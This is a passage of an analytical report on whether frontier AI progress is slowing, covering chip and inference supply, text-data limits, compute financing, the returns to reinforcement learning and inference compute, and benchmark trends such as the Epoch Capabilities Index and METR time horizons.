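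Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the supply of inference in more detail. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests to a large open model, but only 500 million for the very long inputs that AI agents often need. It puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. The demand figures are rough because they rest on proxies such as Google's traffic and the habits of heavy users at Apple and Meta. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and make it harder for developers to choose between serving customers and training new models.

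### Text

By the Chinchilla rule, increasing compute fivefold each year calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year, but the supply of public text grows far more slowly. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers often do this to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

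That window has now opened, and Patel and Han say today's large models can take in hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is the same order of magnitude as the whole estimated stock. Yet OpenAI's pre-training loss fell faster in 2026 than in any earlier year on record. Developers either have not yet run short of data or have found adequate substitutes.

One substitute for new text is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four passes over a text lowered loss almost as well as fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, until extra compute brought no improvement. Four passes quadruple the effective supply, but if demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year, they postpone the shortage by less than two years.

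Synthetic text has no such fixed ceiling, but its value is less certain. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the quality of the text collapsed. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the collapse did not occur if they kept the original human text and added the synthetic text to it. Developers keep their human text, so the second result is closer to their situation. But a model can avoid collapse without improving much, and published work does not show how far synthetic text can replace new human writing at the frontier. Patel and Han, who did not test this, note that the laboratories use synthetic data widely.

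Companies can also buy text. According to a 2025 ruling in a copyright case, Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books. Five million books of 130,000 tokens each would contain 0.65 trillion tokens, or about 0.2% of the estimated stock of public text, so purchases like this improve the quality of training data much more than they increase the amount.

Patel and Han's experiment suggests that data quality has mattered a lot. Six years of better data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while six years of better model recipes were worth only a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 data set they used, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Data sets from 2025, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers train a classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Improvements in data and in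 recipes hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and then stopped growing, efficiency gains at that rate would preserve a little under 30% of the trend's earlier pace, according to a rough estimate using h = 1.9 in the formula above.

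However, the experiment is a poor guide to frontier models. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 94 million times that of Patel and Han's biggest runs, and the balance between data and recipes probably changes with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully selected text, while large ones may be able to train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering would also leave a large model with so little text that it would have to make dozens of passes over it, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using a larger data set of lower average quality.

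The gains from recipes probably grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little or even do harm in small runs, but help more as compute increases. In his hypothetical example, a new model design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Patel and Han add that much research on models has made large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, a benefit that barely shows up in tests with 10^19 operations. Their ratio of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of data is therefore probably too high for frontier models, but the experiment is still good evidence that selecting better text can substitute for a lot of compute.

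If pre-training has improved mainly through better data, a shortage of text would slow gains in efficiency as well as growth in scale, because developers can refine a fixed body of text only so far. Patel and Han raise this possibility but have no particular reason to think it is happening. They also report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data by training a model on each candidate data set and measuring the result.

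### Money

Sceptics argue that even if chips and text remain available, each step of progress will be more expensive than the last. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that sustaining the pace of progress requires exponentially more resources. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, traces this argument to diminishing returns and cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. Naam is arguing mainly against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an ever faster rate. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects progress to be extremely rapid compared with that of almost any other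 technology.

AI laboratories' spending on compute is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending rather than cheaper hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months, so performance per dollar improved by about a third each year.

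So far, revenue from customers has kept up with the rising cost of progress. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, compared with annualised compute spending of close to $40 billion in the third quarter. That revenue figure is somewhat generous, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also have slowed during 2026.

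Efficiency also weakens the sceptics' case, because a given level of ability becomes much cheaper after someone has reached it. Epoch AI's overview estimates that the cost of inference at fixed performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But total bills have not fallen, because use has grown faster than unit costs have dropped, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Naam's claim is about the cost of the next advance, which can keep rising while the last one becomes cheap. Efficiency helps to pay for that next advance by bringing in more customers.

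Investors have been willing to lend ahead of this revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, much of which lenders arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest versus 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main constraint in the near term. But the evidence comes from a company whose revenue then rose about fivefold in five months, and lenders might be less generous after a year of disappointing sales.

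The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have less room to fund expansion from their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in that year's third quarter. Axios put such spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Once spending exceeds operating cash flow, further growth depends increasingly on borrowing, and therefore on lenders' confidence in future revenue.

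Present growth rates cannot last long. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling each year, it would exceed $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029. If AI revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation that You and Bye call very naive. Unless AI transforms the economy by then, growth in compute spending has to slow, and capability growth will slow with it unless efficiency improves faster.

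AI systems that do research might produce that improvement. METR, in a report that Noah Smith quotes, found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the company's current speed-up. But researchers also need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four laboratories to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In one version of their model the two are good substitutes, so more AI researchers could compensate for scarce chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding one helps little without adding more of the other. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the research at any laboratory.

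## Returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute

OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, yet in that time its models went from failing most problems in a hard school mathematics competition to solving most of them. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in this period to post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, and to the shift to reasoning models. Those methods also use compute, so the question, as with pre-training, is how much improvement each additional unit of compute brings and how long that can continue.

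### How reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a computer can check. In a simplified version of a common algorithm, the developer has a pre-trained model attempt one mathematics problem 16 times, each time writing a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A checking program gives 1 point to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. If four attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the others less probable, in proportion to these differences. A full training run repeats this for many thousands of problems.

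Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without anyone showing it how. Attempts that break a problem into steps, check a result or abandon a bad approach are correct more often, so training makes these habits more common. They also add text, so the reasoning gets longer. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The May 2025 version wrote about 23,000.

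In RL, a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same score and there are no better attempts to favor. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. RL also depends on pre-training, because the base model must sometimes reach a correct answer for RL to reinforce.

### How inference compute improves answers

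A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do very little. A long chain of reasoning gives it thousands more steps, each of which can build on earlier results already in the text.

Repeated sampling uses the compute on separate attempts instead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give 99%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts at the same problem. Developers also need a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a test suite for programs or a proof checker for formal proofs. Without one, they can take the most common answer, but that can be wrong even when some attempts are correct.

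*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often at least one of k attempts at a programming task passed its tests, using models of up to 17 billion parameters trained at Apple. The negative logarithm of this pass rate fell as a power of k, and it fell faster for models with more training compute, so extra attempts helped those models more.

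Teams of agents combine long reasoning with parallel work. A lead model divides a job into parts, gives them to other copies of the model, then checks and assembles the results. The copies can explore several approaches at once and take in more material than a single chain of reasoning could hold. This helps less when each part of the job depends on the one before, and a mistake by the lead model can waste the other copies' work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that the gains from inference compute depend on the task and on how the system searches for answers and verifies them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one long attempt with several parallel ones under the same total budget and found that the effect varied by benchmark.

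### The usual shape of the returns

Pre-training loss has no obvious upper or lower limit in practice, but a test score cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit the results of RL with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with RL compute C. R0 is its score before RL, and A is the score it would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute needed for half the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches A. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

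OpenAI published the best-known charts of these returns when it announced o1 in September 2024. One showed o1's AIME score rising with RL compute, the other with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, worked out that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase. A hundred times the inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

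These readings fit the formula neatly if the score can range from 0% to 100%. The odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong one) then equal (C/M)^B. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds 16-fold, from 1/4 to 4, so each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplies the odds by 4. Each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies them by only about 2. The table uses these two factors to show how much ten times the compute raises the score from different starting points.

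| Score before | After 10 times the inference compute | After 10 times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 94% | 98.5% | 97% |

Using ten times the inference compute raises a score by about 4 points at the bottom of the scale, 30 in the middle and 4 near the top. Returns per unit of compute diminish even in the middle. If a score of 20% takes one unit of compute, 50% takes ten and 80% takes a hundred, so the second gain of 30 points requires ten times as much additional compute as the first.

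Only the middle of the table is based on OpenAI's measurements of o1, but later data support the RL column. Ord found that scores on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Doubling the odds once for each tenfold increase would take 26% to 85%, close to the 88% he found.

Gains near the top of the scale look small partly because accuracy is measured in percentages. When a model improves from 94% to 98.5%, it makes a quarter as many mistakes, and its odds of a correct answer rise about fourfold, as they do between 20% and 50%. Making fewer mistakes matters most in long tasks, where errors compound.

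Many models also stop improving well below 100%. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models, whose scores rose quickly with the logarithm of compute and then levelled off. This happened below 10^16 operations per question on easier mathematics benchmarks, and took much more compute on harder ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion parameters between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 28.2% with 500 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. These models are small by 2026 standards, and each test used a single way of spending compute, so another model or a better search strategy might overcome the limits they reached.

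The most important number in the formula is the ceiling A, and it is also the hardest to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) did not run every model until its curve flattened, because that would have taken too much compute, and its data barely constrained A. It fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both the S-curve and the straight line fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Both predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but did worse on coding and planning. Forecasts that involve a further thousandfold increase in compute go far beyond this range, whether they predict continued gains or a plateau.

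A straight line on such a chart is also less impressive than it looks, because simply making more attempts can produce a similar line, as Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025). The o1 chart alone could not show that the model was reasoning more cleverly rather than just making more attempts, though Ord guessed that it was.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models clearly improved without better pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. These scores match the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a slightly smaller gap. OpenAI made the 22-point gain in 11 months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning, it would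 have taken more than three and a half years.

Lorica credits RL with much of o3's gain. Some of the rest came from inference compute, since o3 writes long reasoning before it answers and GPT-4o does not. Better training examples and tool use probably also contributed, and comparing only two models is not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 fits Ivanov's broader finding that open models keep improving at constant loss. However, pre-training still matters. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a 2025 essay on the economics of training, open-source projects have found that RL works much better on models with more pre-training compute. A company could improve the same base model with RL for a time and still need a better one later.

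### The case for limits

Ord begins by distinguishing two ways RL can make a reasoning model better than its base model. It can improve the model's reasoning within the same number of tokens, or it can enable the model to make good use of more tokens. The second makes every answer more expensive.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of RL itself from that of longer reasoning. He used Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, with the preceding Sonnet model standing in for its base. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and asked how well it would have done with only as many tokens as the older model. He attributed any advantage that remained at that token count to RL itself, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

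| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens to get the full benefit. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, part of the gain at equal length came from that improvement, and RL's share is even smaller. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without RL, so the split explains the running costs better than it explains the improvement. The split also covers only one early reasoning model from one company. Ord notes that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important.

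He then argues that scaling up RL added little to total compute only because developers started with so little RL. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute. Raising RL from 1 unit to 10 increases the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Raising it from 10 to 100 increases the total by 82%, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5. Each tenfold increase roughly doubles the odds.

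Developers quickly made the cheap increases in RL compute. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said the model had used ten times as much RL training compute as before. That July, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In October, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far from that point. He thought another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning, but expected it to be the last cheap one.

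If he is right, RL could speed up progress only once. While RL is a small share of training compute, a company can increase it a hundredfold in a year without adding much to its budget. Once RL is about half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. If that budget grew fourfold a year, RL would contribute about 30% as much progress each year as it did during the hundredfold growth, because log 4 is about 30% of log 100.

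Ord also estimates that matching the gain from one of the hundredfold increases in pre-training between early GPT models would require about 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more RL compute, which no company could afford. This estimate is the weakest part of his argument, because he multiplies two rough estimates and extrapolates both well beyond the data. His more modest claim, that further tenfold increases in RL are now expensive, depends only on arithmetic and an estimate of RL's current share.

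In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Ord offers an explanation for RL's poor returns. In pre-training, the model gains information from each token of text, at most about 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a result, which provides at most one bit. At 3 bits per token, pre-training then provides about 30,000 times more information per token, or about 3 million times more for a job that takes a million tokens. The result provides a full bit on average only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it provides about 0.47 bits.

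Ord cautions that the figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that developers can raise them for RL by giving partial credit. Some information is also far more useful than other information. Knowing whether a proof was correct may help a model more than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. A base model may already have most of the skills it needs, in which case a few bits could be enough to teach it when to use them. RL's measured success suggests that something like this happens. Ord guesses that RL produces deep skill in the areas developers train on, with less of the unexpected breadth that came from pre-training.

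Inference compute has no similar learning problem, but an answer with 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much, and that cost can't be spread across more customers. Ord also thinks longer reasoning gives a model more time to work on a problem, not greater intelligence. If RL was nearly exhausted and pre-training had stalled, as he believed in late 2025, longer reasoning was the main remaining way to turn compute into better results.

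### Falling costs and better training

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

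Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer has an expensive model solve problems with long reasoning, then trains a smaller model to imitate the solutions. The smaller model learns from every token of a good solution rather than from a single pass-or-fail result, which avoids much of the inefficiency that Ord describes. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software and chips also reduce the price of each token.

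If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, a result that takes ten times more inference compute today will return to the original price in 12 to 17 months. This helps users who can wait, but helps less at the frontier. Epoch AI warns that the price decline might slow. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and a very small model may never become a good general agent.

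Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure for RL. Ord estimated it from a few points on charts without numbers, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one small experiment that Epoch AI cites, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks. If the same were true at the frontier, ten times the RL compute would multiply the odds by about 4, as inference compute does, and going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget.

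Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes how Ord counts inference costs. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the relevant measure is the AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose a model costs $2 to run on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor costs $16 on one that takes eight hours. The successor's bill is eight times as large, but it is the same fraction of what a person would cost. Only a rise in that fraction would bring AI closer to being too expensive to use.

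Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* applies this distinction to METR's tests of how long a task AI agents can complete. A simple check is whether inference cost doubles faster than task length. If the two double at the same rate, longer tasks explain the higher cost. This is a good answer to the claim that progress is making AI too expensive to use, but Ord's point about compute still holds, since serving millions of longer tasks requires many more chips.

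*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that newer models did better mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably, and less because they used tokens more efficiently. This gives some support to both sides. A model that can solve tasks its predecessor could not has gained something beyond extra time. But because using fewer tokens per task was not the main source of progress, much of the fall in costs has to come from cheaper tokens.

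### What happened in 2026

Ord's analysis implied that progress would slow soon after late 2025, and some forecasters expected the speed-up that began in 2024 to fade in 2026 or 2027. The speed-up had not faded by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of public models.

One reason is that Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled soon became out of date. The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply from early 2026. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* had predicted this return to pre-training in 2025 on economic grounds. It argued that the cost of long reasoning, which Ord saw as a limit, would eventually grow so high that a larger base model would be cheaper to serve, because it needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

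It is harder to tell whether RL itself kept producing gains. In November 2026 a pseudonymous LessWrong member argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI frontier began advancing about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Many people attributed this to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same RL speed-up arriving later. On this account, each company's pace roughly doubled once, which supports part of the once-only argument. But the faster pace then continued, whereas under that argument it should fall back as RL becomes expensive.

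The revival of pre-training could have hidden such a decline, which would help explain why Cotra and Denain found no break in the ECI matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Alternatively, RL may have continued as before, and lower loss may add less to benchmark scores than people assume. Figures for the RL compute used to train each 2026 model would help distinguish between these explanations, but leading laboratories often keep them confidential.

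Anthropic does not seem to think that RL is exhausted. Lorica reports its concern that a limit on pre-training loss would encourage companies to get more out of RL, and this would matter little if RL had few gains left to offer. Such a limit would also test the returns to post-training and inference better than anything has so far, because any further gains would have to come from them if companies held loss steady and kept training their models with RL. Ivanov's estimate for open models, if it also applies to the leading closed ones, suggests that progress would continue at about half its usual pace (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

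## Whether measured capabilities have slowed

A limit on progress would eventually show up in what new models can do. Researchers look for it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. On the two measures that cover the longest period, the best models improved faster after 2024 than before, and record scores up to November 2026 show no slowdown. It is harder to establish how large the speed-up was and how much of it carries over to useful work.

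### How the two main measures work

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further. On a chart of MMLU scores alone, progress would appear to have stopped. Researchers keep writing harder tests, but 40% on a new test and 90% on an old one are not on the same scale.

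Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to provide one. It merged 37 benchmarks when the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, described it. The index assumes that every model has one ability C, that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and that they determine the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores in its database.

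This works even if no model has taken every test. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an early model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The formula places the model's ability 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. If a later model scores 73% on the new benchmark, its ability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and therefore 2 units above the early model's. The method can also compare two models that share no test, as long as a chain of other models connects them.

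A straight line on the ECI means the best model gains the same number of points every year. On any one benchmark, a gain of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in points as going from 73% to 88%.

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its scale. METR pays programmers to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

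odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do everything a person does in 12 hours. The two horizons imply that b is about 2/3. On this curve, such a model would complete about 94% of 11-minute tasks and 20% of 96-hour tasks.

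Researchers usually plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means it doubles at regular intervals. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The growth rate is only approximate, because it depends so much on the choice of tasks.

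### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two that Epoch AI constructed, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. One was a single straight line, one had separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and one allowed a single bend. The other five steepened continuously, and included an exponential curve and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the following six months, added another observation and repeated the process. Checking predictions matters because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data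 without predicting later results any better.

Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the measures, but not on WeirdML V2. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than of the shape of the curve. The result held under four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

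In an update with data to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models were improving by 14 ECI points a year and the best models without reasoning by 6. The first and last scores in each series roughly match those rates. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5, one of the last large models without reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of about 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, the top score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. When o1-mini came out, it scored 6.6 points more than the best earlier model, about a year's progress at the slower rate.

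Epoch AI had earlier estimated gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. That estimate divided the frontier by date instead of by type of model, and its data began in December 2021. The earlier period therefore included the steep climb from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which raises its average. The later period included the jump to reasoning models, which makes a single trend line steeper than separate lines fitted before and after the jump. The pace roughly doubled under both methods.

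Models without reasoning also began to improve faster. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and then by 10 in the next 11 months, so something besides written-out reasoning was helping. The early scores are uncertain, though, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

### The records since then

Four models show how the two measures moved together. The ECI scores are Epoch AI's, and the horizons are those that Lee gives.

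| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, about every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and about every three months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

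The ECI kept rising through 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra then set a record of 169, which Claude Fable 5.2 raised to 174 on its release that month. GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon after and roughly matched it. At 14 points a year, the June record would have grown to about 168 by November. A single score can be off by about three points either way, so it is uncertain how far the record exceeds that trend, but a slowdown would have put it below 168.

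The time horizon has become less informative as models have improved. METR's interval for the best public models in its May report ran from 5 to 61 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR lacks the failures on longer tasks that it needs to find the limit of the model's ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR later corrected the 14-hour estimate to 12. Longer tasks would help, but timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs.

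According to the same report, the companies' unreleased models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours. The title of METR's next update, published in November by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as rapidly improving and increasingly hard to measure. The horizon is now better evidence that models have continued to improve than of how fast they are improving.

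### The dispute over a second speed-up

Some researchers believe that progress sped up again in late 2025, this time because AI was helping to build newer models. Most of the public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

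Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of Anthropic's model improvement (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave increases from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

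When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

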